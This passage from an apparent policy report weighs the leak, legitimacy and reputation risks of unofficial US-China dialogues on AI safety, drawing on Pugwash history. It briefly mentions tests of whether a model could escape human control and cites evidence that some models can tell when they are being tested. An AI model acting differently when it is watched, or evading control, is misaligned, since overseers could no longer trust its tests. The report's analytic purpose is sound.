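|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from introducing outside audits | The details of how a company audits a particular model |
| Regulation and treaties | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Stopping the spread of AI to third countries | When researchers should hold back a publication | How a company protects its weights |
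| Possible disasters | Published research on how AI could go wrong | Problems that a developer has seen in an unreleased model |
| Safety methods | Anomaly detection, power aversion, multi-agent safety | Better ways to train on human feedback |
| Tests of models | How to test whether a model could escape human control | How to test whether a model could help in an attack |

Most of these judgements depend on whether the information is already public and whether it includes technical detail. The last row needs another explanation. To find out the worst a model can do, testers often try to strengthen the ability they are looking for, by adjusting the prompts or training the model further. Instructions for testing whether a model can carry out an attack therefore partly cover how to make it better at attacking. A rival has less use for an AI that escapes the rival's control, but Guest and Williams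 admit that tests for this ability could help developers build more independent agents for any purpose.

Bucknall and colleagues looked at joint research between rivals, which goes further than conversation. They judged each of four proposed areas of cooperation against four risks and reached the following verdicts.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
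|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

*Verification* means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It scores well because the checks can be limited to facts that a country has already agreed to declare. But an inspector in a data centre might also see its security systems, and a partner might build a hidden flaw into the verification tools that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

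*Protocols* are shared rules and good practice, such as a common definition of an AI accident. They rate best because they mostly record what everyone already knows, though governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. *Infrastructure* is shared computers and software. A partner could use shared computers to build something harmful, but general software for running tests reveals little.

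*Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do. Tests for false or biased content are fairly safe to discuss, but tests involving weapons or cyberattacks draw on sensitive expertise. Techniques for bringing out a model's best performance during a test can also improve the model itself. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks.

These ratings need adjusting for a dialogue in which people only talk. The risk of sabotage mostly disappears because there is no shared software in which to hide a flaw, but the risk of giving away expertise remains.

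In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked where the two countries already agree. They collected 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and labelled each relevant passage by the risk or policy it discussed. They rated the overlap as strong on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how a system works, moderate on dangerous capabilities and on testing, and weak on privacy and risk assessments.

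From this they recommend that governments handle both tests of abilities that matter for national security and efforts to keep powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists. They recommend that unofficial dialogues discuss newer ideas, such as registers of advanced models, rules that apply once training passes a set amount of computing power, and the use of AI to make AI safer. Their American evidence is dated, because much of it came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which was no longer in force when they published.

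All three studies treat rules and good practice as fairly safe to discuss, and tests for dangerous abilities as riskier. They disagree about which abilities are too sensitive for an unofficial dialogue. Guest and Williams would allow technical detail on whether a model could escape human control, while Siddiqui and colleagues count self-replication among the national-security abilities they would leave to governments. A safe topic also may not be a promising one. Guest and Williams recommend discussing risk assessments, but Siddiqui and colleagues found little common ground on them.

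None of these researchers measured actual leaks, for example by identifying non-public information in the notes of a real dialogue and checking whether a rival used it. Guest and Williams reasoned from examples, Bucknall and colleagues rated risks by judgement, and Siddiqui and colleagues compared documents without examining leaks. Their work is also connected through Saad Siddiqui, who was a lead author of both 2025 papers, contributed ideas to the IAPS brief, and worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their agreement is useful expert advice, but weak evidence of how often leaks happen.

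### What leaks anyway

The main reply is that a dialogue would barely increase the risk of leaks, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it. Guest and colleagues add that researchers who think an insight should stay secret will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too. They may be especially careful in front of Chinese guests, because everyone involved has heard about industrial espionage.

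A lot of evidence shows that knowledge travels by other routes. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. Developers also release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, and Casper and colleagues estimate that these trail the best closed models by 3 to 12 months. If that gap holds, many secrets about what the best models can do will lose their value within a year.

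Rivals can also learn from a closed model by using it. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. In April 2026, the White House accused groups based mostly in China of doing this on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, three American security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said they had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

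China's foreign ministry rejected the charge and told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. In July, Beijing had accused American firms of training models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

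Distillation will probably continue, whoever is right. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that Washington's plan to stop it would worry China's laboratories. A few remarks at a conference seem trivial compared with the billions of tokens involved in distillation.

The comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the value of a secret doesn't depend on its length. The instruction "think step by step", which improved language models' performance on reasoning problems, is only four words long. A researcher who mentions that a promising approach failed could save a rival months of work. Distillation would be a poor way to learn that, because a model's answers show what it can do but reveal little about how its developers built it.

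Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. The leading laboratories now have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies can't query them. Papers and open-weight models don't reveal much about them either. A participant who has worked with an unreleased model therefore knows things that may not be leaking in any other way, except through theft or spying.

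The reply still holds for most participants and most topics. A retired general or a law professor probably has no laboratory secrets to give away, and a session on published research gives a rival little it couldn't already read. The reply is weak for researchers at the leading laboratories, and it answers the risk of disclosure less well than the risk of leakage. Guest and colleagues assumed that people decide whether to share an insight, but the participant who mentioned the virus tests never decided to share anything about the model's abilities.

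The distillation dispute has also made a small leak more politically damaging. If a Chinese company released a model with a new skill a month after a dialogue, a suspicious official might blame the dialogue, even if the company had learned the skill by distillation or developed it independently. Laboratories that fear this may refuse to send anyone.

### What the safeguards cost

The most cautious rule is to discuss only public information. This almost eliminates leakage, and participants can still learn how the other side interprets the same research and whether it shares their fears. But Guest and Williams concede that discussions of several topics they consider safe would be more productive if participants could draw on what they have seen in unreleased models.

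Limiting a dialogue to published papers also excludes the information that some advocates of cooperation most want shared. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become, so that each can judge whether the other is close to building something catastrophically dangerous. A dialogue under this rule can discuss how such an exchange might work, but it can't begin one.

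A looser rule allows unpublished ideas but forbids technical detail. Guest and colleagues recommend this and a focus on concepts, though they warn that concepts and technical detail are hard to separate in a serious conversation about safety. A moderator enforcing the rule may not recognise a sensitive detail without technical training, and interrupting at the right moment may confirm that the detail matters. Participants who become too cautious may retreat to broad principles, which the role-play in the Thailand talks helped the Chinese side move beyond.

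Conveners can also vet participants and invite those likely to respect the rules. This should reduce deliberate leaks, but it does little to prevent accidental ones, because a trustworthy person can still misjudge what a remark reveals. Strict vetting also shrinks the pool of Chinese experts, which travel controls have already reduced.

The last safeguard, and probably the most effective, is to leave out researchers who work on the most advanced systems, because the remaining participants can't reveal what they don't know. But the dialogue would then lose the people who know which safety measures work on the newest models, and whose employers would have to adopt whatever it proposed. Guest and colleagues suggest excluding these researchers only where they would add little.

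Contributors to the Singapore meeting that led to the 2026 consensus instead published their joint work in a report. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. People who expect to publish have a reason to say only what their employers would approve. They are also less free to say something surprising, and allowing that freedom is the usual argument for meeting in private.

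These safeguards all make a dialogue less useful for solving technical problems. The safest topics are often ones that participants could have learned about by reading each other's papers. A donor who wants experts to get to know one another can accept every safeguard and lose little, but one who wants them to solve a technical problem has to accept some risk of leakage, because a meeting with every safeguard in place can't solve it.

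### A session on testing for cyberattacks

How to test whether an AI model could carry out a cyberattack is an urgent subject for American and Chinese specialists to discuss, but it is also among the riskiest in all three studies. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, and it calls for harder tests. But Guest and Williams advise against sharing technical details of such tests with a rival, and Siddiqui and colleagues would leave them to governments.

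The session can still be useful if it covers how to run and report tests rather than how to make a model attack. Much of the groundwork is public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory already shares some test methods with American and British evaluators. The convener could take the agenda from a published document, such as the Singapore Consensus, so that nobody can infer anything from the choice of topics. The table shows one way to apply the advice in the three studies.

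| Subject | Participants may say | Participants may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Results | What developers have published about released models | How an unreleased model performed, or that a test of it has begun |
| Reporting | That a report should state the model's version, the tools it had and what counted as success | Which unpublished prompts or training methods brought out its best performance |
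| Danger thresholds | That developers should pause if a model can break into a well-defended network unaided | Whether any model is close to doing so |
| Practice targets | How to design an invented company network for tests | How a real power grid or bank is protected |
| Cheating by models | Published evidence that some models can tell when they are being tested | That a new model has started to do this |
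| Software flaws | How quickly a tester should warn the owner of the software | Details of a flaw that nobody has repaired |

The hardest case would be a Chinese specialist asking whether American laboratories had started testing for attacks on power grids. If they had but hadn't made it public, a truthful answer would disclose it. Refusing to answer would also disclose it if the American had already answered no to similar questions. Participants therefore need to agree beforehand not to answer any question about unpublished tests, even when the answer is harmless.

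By lunchtime the group might have drafted a common format for test reports, which would help each country understand the other's published results. The group would not have learned whether either country's newest model had passed the danger threshold, though that is what both governments would most like to know. A government could choose to reveal that in official talks.

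## Experiments and surveys on legitimacy, trust and backlash at home

A dialogue that leaks nothing could still give a hostile government the respectability it wants. Critics who say that talking to a rival "legitimises" it may mean any of three things: the meeting could improve the rival's reputation abroad, strengthen its rulers against their opponents at home, or harm the people who attend by making their own public and government trust them less.

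Social scientists have measured versions of legitimacy, trust and domestic backlash, but none of the closest studies tests an unofficial dialogue. Most are about presidents and prime ministers rather than scientists meeting privately. They are useful mainly for showing how a meeting confers legitimacy.

### Reputation abroad

Gallup regularly asks people around the world what they think of foreign leaders, and sometimes a foreign leader visits during the interviews. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Matush (2021), in *Does Public Diplomacy Sway Foreign Public Opinion?*, used these coincidences as a natural experiment. They collected 86 visits to 38 countries by 15 leaders, including 14 by China's Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. They compared people interviewed in the five days before a visit began with people interviewed in the five days after, 32,456 in all.

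On average, approval of the visiting leader was 2.3 percentage points higher after the visit began. That is a lot for one trip, since approval of a foreign leader typically moves by about 5.5 points in a year. The rise lasted up to about 20 days.

The visits seem to have raised approval of the visitor through news coverage. Approval rose by about 3 points in the 69 visits with confirmed media coverage of public events, but did not rise in the 17 for which Goldsmith and colleagues could not confirm any. Seventeen is a small number, and visits that the press ignores may be unusual in other ways. Still, a private dialogue is more like those visits than like the ones the media covered.

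Publicity about a visit can also backfire. An earlier study by Goldsmith and Horiuchi, summarised by Good Authority, looked at high-level American visits between 2001 and 2006. The visits at first improved foreigners' opinion of US foreign policy, but the effect weakened once the Iraq war began, and there was some evidence of a backlash.

Some dialogues seek attention. Founders Pledge sees an advantage in eminent guests and impressive venues because they "give the entire effort an aura of authority and legitimacy". This is meant to lend weight to the warning about AI, but state television could use footage of the meetings to suggest that foreign experts admire the government.

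### Rulers' security at home

Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, argue that a foreign leader's visit protects a ruler because opponents can take it as a sign that the visitor expects the ruler to last. The visitor's time is scarce, and a deal with a ruler is worth little if the ruler soon falls, so a foreign leader has little reason to visit a ruler who seems likely to fall. A foreign power with a large intelligence service may also know things about a coup's chances that the people planning it don't.

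Suppose a visit takes 1 unit of effort from the US president, brings a concession worth 3 units if the host ruler survives, and causes 1 unit of embarrassment if the ruler falls. With an even chance of survival, the president would expect to gain 1.5 units and lose 1.5, so the trip is worthwhile only if the chance is better than even. A visit therefore suggests that the president thinks the ruler will probably survive, which gives plotters who had put the chance at 30% reason to reconsider.

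Malis and Smith studied 1,156 leaders who held office between 1960 and 2013. Meeting the US president, whether in the United States or the leader's own country, was associated with a 51% to 70% lower risk of losing office, after controlling for factors including economic growth, trade, American aid and recent unrest.

Part of the difference must come from presidents choosing to meet leaders who already look secure. But the link was stronger for leaders facing unrest, and for coups and other irregular removals, which are hard for a visitor to predict. Malis and Smith think this is evidence against selection explaining the whole difference. The protection also doesn't seem to depend on popularity, because Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant change in approval of the leaders who hosted visits. Opponents may dislike a ruler as much as before but expect any attempt to remove him to fail.

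A ruler's opponents can learn almost nothing about his hold on power from an unofficial dialogue. The dialogue takes up none of the U.S. president's time, and professors and retired officials have no special knowledge of how secure the Chinese leadership is. Governments sometimes use unofficial envoys because their presence is a weaker sign of support. In early 2011, when protests threatened President Mubarak of Egypt, the Obama administration sent a former ambassador who had been out of government for more than a decade. Malis and Smith think it chose this envoy to avoid appearing to support Mubarak.

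The risk grows if a dialogue turns into a public ceremony. Leaders often make concessions to obtain public shows of foreign support, according to *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024). In 1978 the British government told the Queen that a state visit was a "mandatory" part of an arms deal with the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu. If a head of state invites a dialogue's participants to a televised meeting, the convener should assume that the host wants to be seen with them. Declining to be filmed would remove most of the danger, but the participants might lose their best chance to be heard.

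### The people who attend

Meeting in private gives less protection to the participants themselves, because their colleagues and governments usually know they attended. Guest and colleagues fear that some observers will regard meeting with the other side as treacherous. Officials may also suspect participants of conducting foreign policy without permission, which in the United States can be a crime under the Logan Act of 1799. The dialogue itself can seem tainted, as the Pugwash conferences sometimes did. Other people who worry about AI safety could then lose influence too, even if they never attended.

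In China, the suspicion may instead be of foreign influence. Founders Pledge warns that an issue can come to seem merely foreign, or a dialogue can look like an influence operation. A Chinese scientist who returns from Singapore calling for slower development may sound as if they are repeating American talking points. Founders Pledge therefore advises foreign participants to raise a danger and ask for the Chinese side's opinion, rather than tell them what to do about it.

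An experiment on American voters gives some idea of how unpopular a friendly gesture towards China can be. Mattes and Weeks (2018) described it and later published it in full as *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In 2017 they told a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens about an imaginary president in 2027, at a time of tense relations with China. Some read that he was a hawk and others that he was a dove. Half then read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and cancelled exercises there, and the rest read that he had changed nothing.

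The gesture raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. When people learned that China had responded in a friendly way, they rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove. They were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and more likely to see a hawk who tried it as a moderate.

The 35-point figure probably overstates the risk to a scientist who joins a dialogue. The imaginary president gave up a military position, while people at a dialogue concede nothing on their country's behalf, and most voters will never hear of the meeting. The hawk's advantage also may not carry over to China, because the theory assumes that leaders answer to voters, as Goldfien (2025) notes in *To Agree or Not to Agree*.

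Participants have more to fear from the few hundred people who decide whom to consult, fund or hire. A survey of American foreign-policy experts comes closer to covering this group. It gave half of them full anonymity and asked the other half to identify themselves. According to The Wire China, the results suggest that experts may be shifting their public views towards the general direction of US policy under Presidents Trump and Biden, whatever they privately believe. If so, they presumably think that dissent could hurt them. But the survey didn't measure the harm from attending a meeting, and most of the experts agreed that the two countries should cooperate on "shared issues of concern".

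The public may object less to unofficial talks if they are about AI safety. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people generally preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, although the result for China was not statistically significant. The experiment did not test support for talks with a rival, and Americans who want safer AI may still not want anyone to discuss it with the Chinese government.

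A donor could pay for a more direct test. Researchers could describe a fictional AI scientist to congressional staff and former officials, randomly vary whether she had attended a private meeting with Chinese experts, and ask whether they would invite her to advise them. Other versions could add guests from third countries or a newspaper story about the meeting. The study would miss the reactions of serving intelligence officers, but it would be better than drawing conclusions from a hypothetical scenario about a president in the Arctic.

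### Does contact build trust?

Some damage to reputations might be worth accepting if the meetings made the two sides trust each other. Many conveners and funders believe they do, and cite *contact theory*, the idea that people become less prejudiced against another group when they meet its members. The theory grew out of research on racial prejudice, including studies of Black and white students who shared rooms.

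In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled more than 500 studies. Their main result, which Founders Pledge quotes, was a mean correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. Squaring that gives 0.046, so contact accounts for only about 5% of the differences in prejudice between people. Tolerant people may also seek out more contact, which would produce some of the correlation even if meeting changed nobody's mind. But studies with better measures tended to find larger effects, so poor measurement probably didn't create the result.

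Experiments that decide at random who meets whom can test whether contact reduces prejudice. *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green, found only 27 such experiments that measured the results after a delay. Contact typically reduced prejudice, but the effects were much weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice than for other kinds. None of the 27 tested racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, and nearly everyone at a US-China dialogue is older than that.

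Field experiments in places with recent violence have had mixed results. In the Nigerian city of Kaduna, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren (2018) randomly assigned young Christian and Muslim men to mixed or single-religion computer classes. After 16 weeks, men in the mixed classes were no less prejudiced than men in the single-religion classes, but they discriminated less against the other group. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa (2020) placed Christian footballers displaced by Islamic State in all-Christian teams or in teams with Muslims. Those with Muslim teammates became friendlier to other Muslim players, but their behaviour towards Muslim strangers changed little.

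The Iraqi result is discouraging for diplomacy, because an American scientist may come to trust a Chinese colleague without trusting the colleague's laboratory, let alone the Chinese army. Dialogues do at least suit contact theory better than state visits do. Contact is supposed to need direct, personal work towards a common goal, which Goldsmith and colleagues say state visits rarely involve. The role-play in the Thailand talks on military AI did involve such work.

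Founders Pledge nevertheless does not base its case for dialogues on this research. It considers many published findings in social psychology unreliable, and doubts that results about prejudice apply to states, which may have real conflicts of interest. Two governments that both want to lead in AI will still compete even if their experts become good friends.

It is also unclear how changing a few people's attitudes would change national policy. A participant has to reach and convince an official, who then has to persuade colleagues who never met anyone from the other side. Those who accept an invitation may also have had little prejudice to begin with. The joint research by American and Chinese scientists that Bucknall and colleagues described did not stop relations between the two governments from deteriorating, though relations might have been worse without it.

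A few people can have more influence in a centralised state. Founders Pledge cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that Soviet reformers could overcome powerful opponents if they won over the general secretary. Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the balance of forces, and those contacts later helped them win policy debates under Gorbachev. The meetings supplied the Kremlin with information, which an official can check without liking or trusting the foreigner who provided it.

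Trust gained in a dialogue may count against a participant, because officials may think that someone who comes home much friendlier to China has been taken in. That could leave the people whom the dialogue changed most with the least influence.

### Precautions that get in each other's way

Guest and colleagues expect good arguments to answer much of the criticism. They argue that everyone is safer if all AI developers understand the dangers, including those in countries one dislikes, and that rivals have often talked for this reason. That may persuade a fair-minded critic, but an ambitious official can accept it and still prefer not to employ someone opponents could call soft on China. Guest and colleagues therefore also suggest practical precautions. The table lists four of these, with the people each should reassure and the people it could put off.

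| Precaution | Whom it should reassure | Whom it could put off |
|---|---|---|
| Guests from third countries | Americans who suspect a private deal with an enemy | Chinese officials, if most of the guests come from US allies |
| Guests with differing views of China | American hawks | Chinese participants who doubt that the hawks are sincere |
| A statement that everyone speaks personally | Diplomats who fear freelance foreign policy | Participants who hoped to hear what the other government thinks |
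| Low publicity | Guests who fear public attacks | Journalists and legislators who later discover the meeting |

Inviting guests from third countries makes a meeting look like an effort to deal with a problem that affects everyone, but suitable guests are hard to find. Guest and colleagues note that the ten countries producing the most AI research were the United States, China, India and seven clear US allies. If a convener invited eight Americans, eight Chinese and one expert from each of the seven allies, the Chinese would face fifteen people from the US side. Adding guests from neutral countries or countries friendly to China would restore the balance, but fewer of them would have the right expertise, and a larger group would find it harder to agree.

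The experiment by Mattes and Weeks gives some support for inviting people with differing views of China, since Americans gave a hawk more credit for conciliation. Founders Pledge thinks some dialogues lean slightly to the left, and it also recommends including conservatives so that a dialogue can survive a change of government. But someone who sees AI mainly as a contest with China is more likely to take a warning about AI's power as a reason to speed up, so a convener would do better to look for hawks who already worry about accidents.

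A statement that participants speak only for themselves is hard to rely on, because an outsider who knows that they usually brief their governments may reasonably doubt that the conversation is purely personal. But keeping the government informed is probably the better protection, because it directly addresses the suspicion that participants are freelancing. Guest and colleagues also advise participants to discuss only AI, not the wider relationship between their countries, which makes them look less like negotiators.

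Low publicity weakens several of the other precautions. If nobody knows who attended, the public can't see that the guests included hawks or Brazilians, and a joint statement without names attracts less attention. Low publicity doesn't hide the meeting from governments, and Guest and colleagues think conveners neither could nor should try to do so. They still see some value in keeping publicity low, because officials may avoid people whom the public has attacked. But secrecy can cause suspicion. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, invited journalists and thought this had saved it from looking like "a secretive meeting of scientists".

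Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the convener names some participants and discloses that others are anonymous. The convener could also publish the agenda and funding sources, which would remove some grounds for suspicion without exposing anyone. The hardest decision is whether to name a hawkish former official who hopes to return to government. Naming that official would reassure American critics more than naming most other participants would, but it could also prevent the official from getting another government job.

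## Cold War archives on propaganda and infiltration

People who fear that a rival government will use a dialogue for propaganda usually have to guess its intentions, but historians have read the orders that Moscow gave its delegates to the Pugwash Conferences.

The Pugwash conferences grew out of a 1955 manifesto against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein. In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, where the American businessman Cyrus Eaton had an estate. Dozens of meetings followed, and in 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had run it for decades. According to the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, a basic rule is that people take part as private individuals, not as government representatives.

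### How Moscow chose and instructed its delegates

The Soviet members represented their government from the start. Drawing on the records of the Soviet Pugwash Committee, the historian Fabian Lüscher reports in the collection *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) that the Communist Party's leaders approved all four members of the first delegation. Three were scientists, led by Alexander Topchiev, a chemist who was vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had been a party member since 1932. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but he was watching the meeting for the KGB.

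The delegates carried written instructions. Their instructions for the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, ran to twelve pages and covered almost every argument that might come up. They had to press for a ban on nuclear tests, use the launch of Sputnik to show how urgent the ban was, and maintain that nuclear weapons endangered health but nuclear power stations did not. At the third conference, in Austria, they had to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East and advertise Soviet science.

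Moscow also used the conferences to influence opinion at home. In August 1957 Foreign Minister Gromyko pointed out that scientists' opinions influenced the public, and proposed a campaign. Within about a month, the party had filled the newspapers with praise for Pugwash, collected 198 scientists' signatures against nuclear weapons and brought more than 2,000 scientists and scholars together in Moscow. The opening speaker told them that the government took "the same point of view" as they did.

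Many Western members of Pugwash already wanted to end nuclear tests, so the Soviet press could present Soviet policy as the verdict of the world's scientists without Moscow having to change anyone's mind. But that policy was not consistent. The third conference ended in Vienna in September 1958 with a declaration read to an audience of 10,000, and Khrushchev resumed testing ten days later.

### Money, agents and joint statements

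The Soviet bloc infiltrated Western peace movements. Founders Pledge, citing Thomas Rid's history of disinformation, *Active Measures*, describes two operations that funded these movements and placed agents in them: MARS, run by the KGB, and Friedenskampf ("struggle for peace"), run by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Moscow also strictly controlled an international organisation, the World Peace Council. Pugwash, by contrast, was founded by Westerners, and the Soviet foreign ministry preferred friendlier groups until Khrushchev overruled it.

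The archives prove that the party picked the Soviet delegates to Pugwash and told them what to say, and that at least one of them worked for the KGB. The presence of agents and money in the peace movement does not prove that anyone steered Pugwash's conclusions. Vetting funders could have exposed some of the money behind MARS, but it would not have stopped Pavlichenko, who came openly as a member of an invited delegation.

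The most direct claim of Soviet steering comes from Topchiev, who told the Academy that the Soviet view had prevailed over strong opposition in the Vienna declaration. But he was reporting to people who could stop the trips, so he had a strong reason to describe them as victories. After the 1960 conference in Moscow, the public statement described the discussions as "cordial and constructive", while the Soviet delegation reported internally that the Americans had made accusations from the beginning. Each account suited its readers, so the secret reports aren't necessarily more reliable than the public statements.

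American officials thought the Soviets had steered a Pugwash working group in 1964, when it met at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia and unanimously opposed an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson of the State Department called the conference "a one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". The American biologist Bentley Glass replied privately that the department was overestimating support for the plan at home. Glass was probably right, since Washington soon dropped the plan. The group's Western members may have sincerely opposed it, even though their conclusion also suited Moscow.

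Joint statements could favour Moscow even without agents or bribes. Suppose both superpowers have done something shameful and everyone has to approve the text. The Soviet delegates must block any criticism of Moscow, while the Americans are free to criticise Washington and many of them want to. The published statement then condemns only the United States, although nobody has lied. Thompson made this complaint after the 1965 conference in Venice. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who was sympathetic to Pugwash, remembered the Russians at one conference "relentlessly and skillfully" presenting their view and insisting on their wording.

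Conveners could avoid this by publishing no joint statement, or by limiting it to technical matters. But Soviet scientists had to show the party that the meetings were worth attending. Foy Kohler, another American diplomat, understood that the US participants regarded one such statement as "bacon" for the Soviets to take home, though he still thought it harmed Pugwash's reputation. A delegation that went home with nothing might not have been allowed to attend again. In 1967 the political scientist Steven Muller suggested a compromise: delegates would keep their denunciations to one plenary session and discuss prepared papers in the working groups.

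### What suspicion cost

In 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd published a report that called the conferences "communist conclaves" and their American members dupes. Its evidence was largely friendly articles in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*. The historian Paul Rubinson, in the Kraft and Sachse collection, finds that the report did little harm at first. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended two of the conferences, and American members had their greatest influence around the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

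Kennedy had sent greetings to the conferences, but in 1964 Johnson's White House refused to send any to the one in Karlovy Vary. A State Department official had warned of "congressional criticisms of Pugwashery" in an election year, and Johnson is on record as fearing that Dodd could destroy him by accusing him of being soft on communism. A report with poor evidence may therefore have done its harm three years later, by frightening a politician who probably didn't believe it.

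Suspicion also changed how the Americans behaved. Bernard Feld, who led the American group, admitted that he took a more "establishment" line in Venice than usual because Washington seemed to be treating the conference as a test. Worry about Soviet control had given the US government some influence over what an independent scientist said. Then in 1967 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had secretly funded student, academic and labour organisations, and Feld's colleagues had to check whether they had taken any of the money. It seems they had not, and Feld joked that the CIA must have thought them "too unreliable or too ineffectual" to support.

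Eaton had paid for several early conferences, but he was a friend of Khrushchev's and had accepted the Lenin Peace Prize. In the early 1960s the American group took the expensive precaution of no longer accepting his money. In 1963 it approached about thirty foundations, and most turned it down. By 1967 its organisers had gone back to Eaton to ask for $10,000.

The group's troubles had other causes besides suspicion. Feld reported in 1965 that most of its old supporters were now giving to civil rights. Johnson generally disliked scientists' advice on foreign policy, especially on Vietnam, and the superpowers needed Pugwash less once they were talking regularly. Rubinson concludes only that anti-communism must have played "at least a small part" in Pugwash's poor image among officials. Two decades later, a Reagan administration official still described Pugwash figures as "an unwitting tool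 of the Kremlin, if not worse". The phrase is good evidence that suspicion can damage a dialogue's standing, but it doesn't show that the Kremlin controlled Pugwash.

### Black boxes and the test ban

Ideas also travelled from Pugwash to Moscow. The best-known example concerns underground nuclear tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and Moscow objected. Pugwash scientists suggested "black boxes", sealed seismic detectors on each country's territory that would record tremors automatically. Outside experts could study the recordings, so fewer foreign inspectors would have to visit.

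In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three "black box" monitoring stations on Soviet soil. The two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which countries could detect from a distance without the black boxes.

The evidence that the idea went through Pugwash is good. Wiesner credited the conferences with it, and so did Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg is the better witness because Wiesner had attended the meetings he was praising. Khrushchev's letter shows that the idea reached the highest level of government. The evidence that it led to the treaty is much weaker. Founders Pledge says the proposal helped move deadlocked talks forward, but the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had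 just given both leaders a more urgent reason to want an agreement.

### Missile defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower's defences against nuclear missiles. The argument for it was that such defences could lead the other side to build more missiles. If each side has 100 missiles and one builds a defence that can stop half of them, the other needs 200 to pose the same threat as before, and will probably build them. Both sides will then have spent a great deal of money, and there will be more missiles in the world.

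The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann made this case at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Soviet participants were sceptical, but the conversation continued, partly in a smaller Soviet-American study group. The origins of that group are unusually well documented. At Lac Beauport in 1958, the physicist Leo Szilard had suggested unofficial talks between the two countries' scientists. Topchiev and two senior figures in the Soviet nuclear programme took the proposal to Khrushchev that June, and the party leadership approved it the same month. The meeting took place in Moscow in 1960. The files show that an American's idea reached the Kremlin and got an answer, though the idea was only to hold a meeting.

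The main source on the treaty is Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which follows the argument from American scientists to Soviet ones and then to the Soviet leadership. A later case study by Rani Martin, which Founders Pledge cites, describes how the meetings could have helped by supplying new policy ideas and building trust. Martin thought they had probably made a difference.

The evidence gets weaker at each stage. American scientists certainly put the argument to Soviet colleagues, and some of those colleagues seem to have accepted it, but whether they persuaded their leaders is less clear. In June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur, Premier Kosygin still rejected the argument when the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it in person. Soviet leaders changed their position over the next few years, but by then they had heard the argument from the American government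 too, and the United States had begun to build a missile defence that Moscow wanted to limit. Pugwash may have prepared them to accept the argument, but nobody has shown that there would have been no treaty without it.

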